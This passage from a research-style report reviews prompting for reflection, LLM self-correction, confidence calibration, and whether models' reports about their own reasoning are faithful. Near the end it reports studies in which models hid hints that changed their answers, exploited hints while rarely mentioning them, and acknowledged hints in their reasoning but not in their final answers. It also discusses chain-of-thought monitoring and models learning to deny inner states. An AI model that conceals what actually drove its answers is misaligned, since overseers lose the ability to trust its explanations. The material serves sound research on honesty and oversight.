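Neither company has given up reflective instructions altogether. Anthropic still offers a line that tells Claude to reflect on the quality of tool results before choosing the next step. Like OpenAI's final check, it specifies when to reflect and what to examine. Demski's request for counterexamples is similarly specific, so it is a better candidate to keep than a general instruction to be thoughtful, though the evidence for specific instructions is also thin.

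Some older prompt instructions may cause a model to refuse a request. The guide lists a refusal category called "reasoning extraction" for Claude Fable 5, so a prompt that seeks a more careful answer by telling the model to write out all of its private thinking risks a refusal.

### Where reflection hurts, and what it costs

Reasoning before answering doesn't suit every task. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) found no overall gain from step-by-step prompts on abstract pattern puzzles, and in one multiple-choice version all the models tested did worse. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's numerical ratings with people's and found that the correlation fell by 0.15 when the prompt required reasons before the score. People may make such judgments from an overall impression, and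 a model that has to list reasons could give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words.

These models are old, but *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites a similar result for reasoning models. Adding a chain-of-thought prompt significantly lowered their performance on a variety of tasks from cognitive psychology, and lowered other models' performance less. Ariel and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning added a median of only 0.7 points on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages.

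More thinking can still help when a model would otherwise do too little. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* describes two conversations in which ChatGPT was asked to count the references in a document. In one, it thought for less than 5 seconds and answered 77, which was wrong. In the other, it thought for about 400 seconds and answered correctly. The report therefore recommends telling models to "think hard". Two conversations are weak evidence that this wording helps, but they do show a trade-off between speed and accuracy, since the correct count took at least 80 times as long.

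Token use can be similarly uneven. In an example from Ariel and colleagues, one model used 12 tokens for a forced answer to a division problem, 84 for a requested answer and 218 for a step-by-step one. The forced answer was wrong and the step-by-step answer was right. If these lengths were typical, and the instruction raised accuracy by 2.7 points as it did for Qwen4-Max, each additional correct answer would require about 5,000 extra tokens. That expense is easier to justify for a medical question than for sorting a million support emails. For routine work, a developer can lower the effort setting or set a hard limit on output. Anthropic notes that such a limit must leave room for both the thinking and the reply.

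## Asking a model to check and correct its own answer

Instructions to reflect before answering can only affect the model's first answer. In self-correction, the model receives another prompt with instructions to find faults in that answer and try again. Many users do this by hand when they type "Are you sure?", and researchers have automated it.

### The basic loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built the loop from one model and three prompts.

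1. The model answers the request.
2. It reads the request and its answer, and writes a critique. Examples in the prompt show critiques that point to a particular passage and propose a concrete change.
3. It reads the request, the earlier versions and the critiques, and writes a new version.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the critique finds nothing more to improve or the loop reaches its limit, which was four rounds in their tests.

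In one example, the model had to write code that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*, and its first version added them one at a time. In its critique, the model called this slow and suggested the formula *n*(*n*+1)/2, which it used in the second version.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-4. The dialogue figures are the shares of comparisons that each version won.

| Task | First answer | After the loop |
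|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a text | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making a program faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School maths problems | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The critique in this loop relies only on the model's own judgement, which seems to be good enough for a dull reply or slow code. On the maths problems, ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" 94 percent of the time, although a quarter of its first answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When something outside the model identified the wrong answers, the gain in maths rose to more than 5 points.

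### Separate questions about the facts

A model can also check a draft by answering factual questions about it. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks for politicians born in New York. The model's draft includes Hillary Clinton. The model then writes a question for each name, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", and answers each one without seeing the draft. It answers Chicago for Clinton, so it leaves her out of the final list.

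The method works because models can often answer a separate question about a fact correctly even when they get that fact wrong in a longer text. Only about 17 percent of the names in Llama 65B's lists were right, but the model answered about 70 percent of the questions about individual names correctly. The best version of the method raised the share of right names to 36 percent. It did this mostly by deleting names, including 77 percent of the wrong ones but also 36 percent of the right ones.

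Hiding the draft makes the check more effective. The table shows the share of facts in Llama 65B's short biographies that a fact-checking program could confirm.

| Method | Confirmed facts |
|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% |
| Each question answered separately, without the draft | 63.7% |
| The same, plus a step that compares each answer with the draft | 71.4% |

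A model tends to repeat an earlier mistake when that mistake is still in its context. Yes-or-no questions worked less well than open ones. In some examples, ChatGPT agreed with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true, so "Where was she born?" is a better check than "Was she born in New York?"

The answers still come from the same model, so the method can't catch an error the model makes consistently. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm wrong answers in fields such as engineering, where the information needed is detailed and often changes.

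### Signals from outside the model

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, based the critique on the results of an agent's actions. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the note stays in its context for the next attempt. In a text-based household simulation, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took a mug from the desk with the lamp, then went to a different desk and failed because it tried to use the lamp there. Its note recorded which desk had the lamp, and the second attempt succeeded. With up to 12 rounds of such notes, agents completed 130 of 134 household tasks.

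For coding tasks, GPT-4 wrote up to six tests of its own, and the software ran them. Shinn and colleagues tried the tests and the written reflection separately on 50 hard Rust programming problems.

| Runs tests | Writes a reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so any one of these differences could be due to chance. Shinn and colleagues suggest that without tests the model had no way to check whether a program already worked, so it damaged some that did. With tests but no reflection, the tests showed that something had failed, but the model didn't fix it.

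A test result is reliable only if the test is right. On one set of Python problems, 1.4 percent of the programs that passed GPT-4's own tests were wrong, and the method raised the score from 80 to 91 percent. On another set, 16 percent of the passing programs were wrong, and the score fell from 80 to 77 percent.

### The condition for a gain

Whether a loop helps depends on how many wrong answers it repairs and how many right ones it spoils. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of right answers that the loop spoils, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it repairs, then

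new accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the loop spoils 10 percent of the right answers and repairs 30 percent of the wrong ones. It loses 8 answers and gains 6, so accuracy falls to 78 percent, even though the loop is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Accuracy rises only if

*c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

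which is 4 in this example. The same loop can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one.

| First accuracy | Necessary ratio of *c* to *f* | Accuracy after a loop with *f* = 10% and *c* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 75% | 3 | 75% |
| 80% | 4 | 78% |
| 90% | 9 | 84% |
| 95% | 19 | 87% |

Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that if 95 percent of a model's first answers are right, a self-correction loop that makes more than one in 19 of them wrong lowers accuracy, even if it fixes every wrong answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) uses the same formula and notes that the problem is especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

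More rounds don't solve this, because if *f* and *c* stay the same, accuracy moves towards *c* / (*c* + *f*), which is 75 percent here, whatever it was at the start. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) also describes accuracy approaching a limit, and in its tests Llama3-8B came close to its limit after five rounds. An outside signal that reliably protects right answers makes *f* zero, which raises the limit to 100 percent. In practice *c* probably falls from round to round, because the easiest errors disappear first.

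### The evidence that self-correction fails

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer, review their answer and answer again, with no outside information. They then repeated a setup from earlier studies, in which software checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right.

| Model and test | First answer | One round | Two rounds | With the answer key |
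|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Every model did worse after two rounds of self-correction without the answer key than it did on its first attempt. Using the key prevents the loop from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but someone who already has the right answers doesn't need the model. The key can also make random guessing look like self-correction. The common sense questions have five options, so once the first choice is ruled out, two random guesses among the other four have a 50 percent chance of including the right one. Guessing alone would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 to about 88 percent, close to the 89.7 percent it reached with the key.

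Two of GPT-3.5's answers show how the instruction to "find problems with your answer" can help or harm. One problem asked for the cost of gift bags for 16 invited guests, a quarter of whom would not come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests twice and answered $18. After the instruction, it identified the error and corrected the answer to $24. The other problem asked for the cost of eating two yogurts a day for 30 days, at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but after the instruction it reported a mistake in its calculation and abandoned the right answer.

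Huang and colleagues also objected that studies of self-correction compared it with weak alternatives. When several copies of a model debated their answers, nine responses reached 83.0 percent on the maths problems, but a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2 percent. In the Self-Refine task with up to 30 concepts, the first prompt did not clearly require the model to use all of them, though the critique stage did. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8 percent of the concepts on the first attempt, and the self-correction loop then lowered this to 75.1 percent.

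### Replies and conditions

One reply is that an instruction to find problems implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wordings, and the mildest, "Verify whether your answer is correct", lowered GPT-4 Turbo's maths score by only half a point. But none of the wordings improved performance. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) goes further with a critic prompt that tells the model not to assume the answer is either right or wrong, and to report an error only if it can name a specific mistake. This rule should protect right answers, but it may also let more wrong ones pass.

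The choice of tests also put the loop at a disadvantage, because GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers to correct among its 200 maths problems. Reitich calculates from the published totals that the first round made between 8 and 17 right answers wrong and corrected anywhere from none to all nine of the wrong ones. The loop lowered GPT-4's score on that test, but this is almost no evidence of how well GPT-4 can correct its errors.

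Results on other tests are mixed. *Learn Like Humans* (Hou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that revises the prompt instead of the answer, and compares it with Self-Refine on GPT-3.5. Self-Refine scored 77.8 percent on a reading test, against 74.5 for step-by-step prompting, and 36.4 percent against 16.4 on graduate-level science questions. On a broad test of knowledge, it scored 48.8 percent against 65.8. The accuracy of the model's first answers can't alone explain this pattern, since Self-Refine helped on the reading test, where the model started highest. How often it spoils right answers and repairs wrong ones must differ from task to task.

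Huang and colleagues limit their claim to reasoning. They accept that self-correction may improve style or safety, because a model can often judge whether a reply is inappropriate even when it can't find the error in a proof.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed research up to May 2024 and found that self-correction worked under three conditions:

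- The model receives reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code.
- Developers have trained it to correct itself on a large amount of data.
- The task is unusually easy to check, for example because the answer splits into separate claims, as in Chain-of-Verification.

They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone gets models to correct their own answers on general tasks. They also warned against unfair comparisons. A method that searches the web only when correcting an answer should be compared with a first answer that could also use the web.

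According to Kamoi and colleagues, the main bottleneck in self-correction is the critique. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) suggests that revision is also a bottleneck. On a multiple-choice test, reflection without guidance lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points in four comparisons, for instance from 75.0 to 74.1 percent. Guidance based on the right answers raised accuracy in all four. Yet in two cases the guided revisions corrected only 17 percent of the wrong answers, while choosing randomly among the remaining options would have corrected 33 percent. Apparently, a model can have information that its answer is wrong and still return to the reasoning that produced it.

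### Whether trained-in checking is real

Reasoning models check their own work without being asked. Their chains of thought contain many phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and they often recheck the solution after reaching an answer. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined what these late checks achieve in two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, on competition maths.

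The checks helped very little. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little that could have revealed an error. Liu and colleagues' review of metacognition cites a study which found that flawed reflection in reasoning models reinforced errors.

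More useful checks are rare. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 found that part of a triangle was supposed to have an area of 288, while the coordinates it was using gave the whole triangle an area of 81. It concluded that the coordinates were only for drawing the figure and started again without them. Finding the cause of the contradiction showed what to change. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the many cases in which a model restarts without examining why the first attempt failed.

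They then tested whether a prompt could produce this kind of reflection. They took 62 cases in which one of the models had failed to correct a wrong answer and cut off the chain of thought after that answer. They added instructions and examples that prompted the model to find the cause of the failure, consider what would have happened otherwise and adjust its strategy. With these additions, the models got 43 of the 62 right.

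This repair rate of 69 percent is impressive, but every answer in the experiment was wrong, so it couldn't measure how often the prompt spoils right answers. Asking for the cause of a failure could do harm when the answer was right. In Chen and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1 had solved 87 percent of the problems from one competition. If the repair rate held there, the prompt would help only if it spoiled fewer than about 10 percent of the right answers. On an easier set, where the model was right 96 percent of the time, the threshold would be under 3 percent. The experiment also didn't include a second attempt without the special instructions, which would have repaired some answers by luck.

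The results also cover only checks made after an answer. Training may make a model better at catching errors while it is still working, as in the triangle problem, and that would show up as a better first answer. Both models are from early 2025. Chen and colleagues found more effective self-monitoring in MiniMax-M2, a newer model, so current models may check themselves better than the DeepSeek-R1 results suggest.

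Stronger models may make errors that are harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 corrected 68 percent of its errors over three rounds, while a stronger DeepSeek model stopped improving after one round, at 20 percent. Calculation slips made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 percent of DeepSeek's. A model can catch a slip by checking its work, but if it set up the problem wrongly, it will often do so again. If this pattern holds for newer models, a strong model has fewer errors it can repair, and it also needs a higher ratio of repairs to spoiled answers to benefit from self-correction.

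### A fresh copy or a different model

The results for Chain-of-Verification suggest that a copy of the model that hasn't seen the draft is a better checker than one that has. But hiding the draft gained only about 3 points for biographies, and the model tested, Llama 65B, was a base model from 2023. The task also matters, because the copy in Chain-of-Verification answers a short factual question, which is easier than finding the mistake in a long argument. A fresh copy also has the same gaps in its knowledge as the original.

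A second model can have different gaps from the first, but it may also be worse. Reitich gave two open models 500 arithmetic problems, then had each solve them again after reading the other's worked solutions.

| Model that answers | Alone | After reading the other's solutions | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 83.8% | 67.4% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 |
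| Mistral | 34.6% | 85.2% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 |

Mistral with help from Llama, the stronger model, did barely better than Llama alone, so it may mostly have copied Llama's answers. Using Llama alone would have been simpler. Llama gave up more than a quarter of its right answers after reading a weaker model's work. Showing a model a second answer is therefore risky if it can't tell which answer is better.

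Some systems divide the work among several copies of a model. In *Beyond Meta-Reasoning*, by Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), one copy solves the problem, a second looks for the first suspicious step, and a third decides whether to accept the answer, patch it or start over. With GPT-4o mini, this system raised accuracy on competition maths from 72.7 percent to 85.1 percent. A majority vote reached 78.9 percent and used about twice as many tokens. The system also carries lessons from one problem to the next, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the division of roles.

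### Repairing missed instructions

Self-correction seems well suited to a long list of instructions, because a checker can go through them one at a time. Elder and colleagues at IBM call their version Instruction Boosting. The first prompt contains all the instructions, so any improvement from revision can't come from adding a missing requirement, as it did in the Self-Refine task. In the simplest variant, a language model judge lists the instructions that the reply broke, and the model rewrites the reply to follow them. The most effective variant generates five rewrites and keeps the one that follows the most instructions according to the judge.

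The method raised per-instruction accuracy by up to 7 points with two instructions and by up to 4 points with ten. Llama 3.3 70B gained the most with ten instructions.

| Llama 3.3 70B with ten instructions | Per-instruction accuracy |
|---|---|
| First reply | 66% |
| Best of five rewrites, chosen by the model as judge | 70% |
| Best of five rewrites, chosen by a program that checks each rule | 75% |

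The model could thus write better replies than it could recognise. When judging replies, it was right about 73 percent of the time. Rewriting a draft five times also worked better than writing five new replies and choosing the best, though it cost slightly more.

Telling the model why the reply had broken an instruction slightly reduced the gain. This is surprising because specific critiques had helped in Self-Refine. Elder and colleagues suspect that the explanations distracted the model. With ten instructions, rewriting also caused 7 of the 538 replies to stop addressing the user's question.

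These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones miss fewer instructions, so there is less to correct. The gap between the two ways of choosing a rewrite is still useful to developers, because a short program can check a word limit or a banned phrase more reliably than the model can, though a rule about tone still needs a judge.

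## Whether a model's reports about its own thinking can be trusted

Self-correction depends on a model's judgement that something is wrong with its answer. Many long prompts require the model to report that judgement directly, by stating its doubt or explaining how it reached its conclusion. Examples include Branwen's terms for doubt and the confidence rating in Metacognitive Prompting. Readers can check an answer against the facts, but they need a special test to check a model's report about its own processing.

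### Calibration and sensitivity

A confidence rating can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Sensitivity is how much higher confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones. Suppose three models each answer the same ten questions and get six right.

| Model | Confidence on six right answers (%) | Confidence on four wrong answers (%) | Average confidence | Calibration error | Sensitivity |
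|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 50, 50, 70, 70, 70 | 50, 50, 70, 70 | 60% | 10 points | 50% |
| B | 90, 90, 90, 90, 70, 70 | 30, 30, 20, 20 | 60% | 20 points | 100% |
| C | 95 each time | 85 each time | 91% | 37 points | 100% |

To calculthe calibration error, answers are first grouped by stated confidence. Each group's gap is the difference between that confidence and the share of its answers that were right, and the calibration error is the average gap over all ten answers. Model A rated five answers at 50 percent and got three of them right, so the gap for that group is 10 points. Sensitivity in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Ratings assigned at random would get 50 percent.

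Model A is calibrated on average, since its mean confidence equals its accuracy, and it has the smallest calibration error of the three. But its ratings are useless for finding mistakes. A user who rechecks the five answers rated 50 percent will find two errors, as many as they would expect to find in any five. With model B or C, the four lowest-rated answers are the four errors.

Model C is badly overconfident, but a user who noticed the pattern could correct for it by distrusting any answer it rates below 90 percent. Rescaling can repair calibration in this way, but it can't add sensitivity to model A's ratings, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong.

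### What meta-d′ measures

Sensitivity depends partly on how good the model is at the task. A strong model often has clear evidence for its right answers and weak evidence for its few wrong ones, so its confidence easily separates the two. Researchers have to account for ability to compare models fairly.

Psychologists do this with signal detection theory, which treats each choice as a decision based on noisy evidence. The quantity *d*′ ("d-prime") measures how well a person or model tells the options apart. Meta-*d*′ measures, on the same scale, how well confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the *d*′ that an ideal judge, whose confidence reflects all the evidence behind each answer, would need for its ratings to separate them equally well.

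If a model has a *d*′ of 2 and a meta-*d*′ of 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, which means that its confidence ratings reflect only some of the evidence behind its answers. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all of that evidence. A ratio above 1 means that the ratings reflect information that the answers did not, such as a mistake detected too late to fix.

In their survey of metacognition, Liu and colleagues report ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 when models state their confidence, and about 0.85 to 1.05 when researchers calculate it from the models' token probabilities. The comparison is rough because the two ranges come from different models and questions, but it suggests that a model's probabilities contain some information about likely errors that is missing from what it writes.

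The rating scale may be part of the problem. In one study in the survey, which included GPT-5.2, over 75 percent of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 consistently improved the ratio. A prompt writer who wants useful ratings could try the shorter scale first, since the change is easy to make.

### What the survey found about current models

Liu and colleagues conclude that models' sensitivity is generally weak to moderate and that they still lack robust metacognition. Models can predict better than chance which tasks they will complete, but their predictions don't improve as the models become familiar with the tasks, and reasoning models do no better than others. Unlike people, models struggle to adjust their confidence after seeing how they performed. In a set of debates that only one side could win, both models reported high confidence.

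Commercial models did show better sensitivity than people on certain tasks, such as predicting the outcomes of American football games, although these experiments often had fewer than 50 examples. Larger models tend to do better than smaller ones.

Longer reasoning can improve answers while making the model a worse judge of them. The survey describes a study in which long reasoning traces raised accuracy but lowered sensitivity, which is how well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The study used only digit-manipulation tasks, so the effect may not extend to ordinary questions.

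In another study, asking models to report their confidence also made them more likely to give up their beliefs under persuasion. A user who argues with a chatbot might therefore find that it gives in more easily if the prompt asks for its confidence.

### MetaFaith and the wording of doubt

Most people read doubt in words such as "probably", not in percentages. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether such words match a model's actual uncertainty, using 16 models and ten sets of questions. They compared the words with the model's consistency, not with the truth. To measure consistency, they asked the same question 20 more times and checked how many of the new answers agreed with the first.

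A second language model rated how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1. The score for a response is

1 − average difference between decisiveness and consistency

When asked who wrote the screenplay for *Partner*, GPT-4o mini answered, "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar." The wording had a decisiveness of 0.25 and the consistency was 0.10, so the response scores 0.85 by this formula. The doubt was appropriate, although the answer was wrong because Bernardo Bertolucci wrote the screenplay.

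The overall score gives equal weight to every level of consistency. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 throughout and scores about 0.5. The 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 without any instruction about uncertainty, and between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each set of questions. The wording of the simple prompts hardly mattered.

The researchers then tried system prompts based on metacognition. One kind told the model it had "high metacognitive sensitivity" and gave it a list of hedging phrases with matching probabilities, such as 0.87 for "highly likely". To find out which part helped, they also tested the list alone. The table shows scores on questions about films, books and people, given as a range where two sets of prompts produced different scores.

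| Model | Simple request to hedge | List of phrases only | List and metacognitive description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The list alone accounts for between half and nearly four fifths of the gain. It contains no instruction to reflect, so much of the improvement comes from giving the model a vocabulary. The metacognitive description without the list also raised scores, to 0.72 for GPT-4o mini and 0.73 for Llama. Accuracy stayed about the same.

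These gains are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they appear, because a model can raise its score by hedging more overall, even if it doesn't hedge the doubtful claims in particular. A model that put "probably" in front of every claim, regardless of the claim's consistency, would score about 0.71, since readers take the word to mean about 69 percent. Hedging every claim at exactly 0.5 would score 0.75, which equals the best result in the table.

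Three graduate students made 120 comparisons between sets of answers, covering 40 questions and three models. In 83 percent of the comparisons, they judged the metacognitive version better at communicating confidence. But their preference, like that of the judges in the Think² study, was for how the answers read.

Telling the model to review its answer and reword it to fit its confidence raised the score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, made little difference for two Llama models, and lowered the score for Qwen2.5 7B from 0.58 to 0.53. All these models are from 2024 or early 2025. The survey reports that more recent work found the same basic failure in leading models, and consistent but moderate gains from metacognitive prompts.

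### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

An explanation is harder to test than a confidence rating, because usually nobody knows what produced the answer. Researchers get around this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

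*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the best-known test of whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers, which Anthropic's researchers published in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so length is a poor sign that an explanation is complete. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

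Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Five of the six kinds were added text, and they changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
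| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question give this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appeal to consistency or authority, which are also the hints most likely to occur in ordinary conversations. If a user mentions an expert's opinion, the model may repeat that opinion and support it with an argument that appears independent.

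Some of the 650 switches in the first row may have happened by chance, in which case the model had nothing to acknowledge. The sixth hint, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, changed 186 answers. If about that many switches in the first row were also due to chance, the true rate of acknowledgment there could be close to 50 percent.

The rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 percent, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a more generous judge could all have contributed. Changing the judge from Claude to a combination of keyword rules and three other models raised the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3 to 98.9 percent. These tests show that omissions are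 common, but we shouldn't treat any single percentage as a model's honesty rate.

Someone who reads only a model's final answer misses most of its acknowledgments of the hint. A keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought and 28.6 percent of the final answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but there may be a simpler explanation, since the prompt asked the model to select one option and did not ask it to justify the choice.

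The gap also depends on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and less than 2 percent of helpful ones.

Models' explanations can also omit the real reason for an answer when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might say yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, and support each answer with a different argument. At least one of those arguments can't be the reason for the answer. Reasoning models still contradicted themselves in this way, though less than other models.

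People have the same weakness. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments from the 1970s in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Newer models may be improving on at least one kind of explanation. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a study in which GPT-5 was about as good as people at reporting how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision, while GPT-4o was not.

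An incomplete chain of thought can also be useful. Young cites researchers who argue that it may still reveal behaviour that matters for safety. A monitor that catches most bad plans in the written reasoning is worth having, as long as nobody treats a clean chain of thought as proof that the model had no bad plan.

### Planting a concept inside the model

In a hint test, the cause is in the prompt, where the model can read it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released in 2025, Lindsey (2026) ran a stricter test on Anthropic's Claude models by placing the cause inside the model.

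To find a pattern that represents a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. He then told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, added the pattern while the model was replying, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The prompt was the same whether or not he added a pattern, so its text did not reveal whether he had.

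A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection, named the concept and made the report before mentioning the word. The last condition matters because a model that has already started writing about bread could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting concepts also did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to answer yes doesn't explain the result.

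In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean" and the model denied noticing anything, but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The concept affected the reply even though the report was false. The successful reports also contained unsupported details, such as a description of one injected thought as "overly intense". Researchers can check only whether the model detected the injection and named the right concept.

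Detection also depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. A custom prompt with a general line such as "notice anything odd in your thinking" is closer to this prompt than to the one that worked, which explained injections.

In another experiment, Lindsey tested a model's reports about its intentions by writing an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into its reply and then asking whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into its activations before that word, it tended to say it had meant the word. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state and not only on the text. The claim to have meant the word was false, because Lindsey had written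 it both times.

### Follow-ups on open models

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B and found moderate detection with no false alarms under several prompts. The base version of Gemma, before any training as an assistant, claimed to detect an injection in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there was one. In another family of models, whose training stages are all public, real detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies.

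The researchers also traced part of the mechanism, in which certain internal features respond to the disturbance and switch off other features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations responsible for refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. Models may therefore learn in training to deny inner states they could report, so a denial is weak evidence as well.

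Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models detect something but dispute what it is. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in the same trials. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, even when explicitly told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. This suggests that the models detect anomalies in general but do not identify their source.

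They also re-examined an experiment in which models learned from examples to predict labels that were based on their own activations. A simple classifier that received only the input words did as well as the models, so reading the text was enough to produce the original result. When the researchers changed the labels so that they no longer related to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

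A harder version of the injection test answers some of these doubts. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". Picking a position at random would be right 10 percent of the time.

| Model | Correct position | Correct "none" without an injection |
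|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the models could not use text they had already generated. They tested each model on the 300 concepts it had located best in preliminary trials, which makes the scores higher than they would be for concepts in general.

One small group of attention heads affected whether the model reported a change, and another helped determine which position it named. Resetting the first group to its normal state suppressed the reports even when information about the position was still present. A model can thus contain accurate information about its own state without reporting it. Zou and colleagues also argue that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and is not just that change translated directly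 into words.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) reports the least encouraging result. The researchers injected states that represent pain into models. These states changed the models' behaviour, the researchers could detect them at the point where the model forms its answer, and training could teach a model to name them without error. But in almost every test, untrained models reported the states no more often than in matched controls. In the one exception, they reported them 2.2 percentage points more often.

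### Two readings of the evidence

One interpretation is that models have a limited but real ability to monitor themselves. This explains why Opus 4.1 never raised a false alarm in 100 trials, why small models can locate a change that doesn't show in the text, and why an injected concept changes a model's account of what it intended. Imitation of human writing can't explain these results, because the text was the same with and without the injection.

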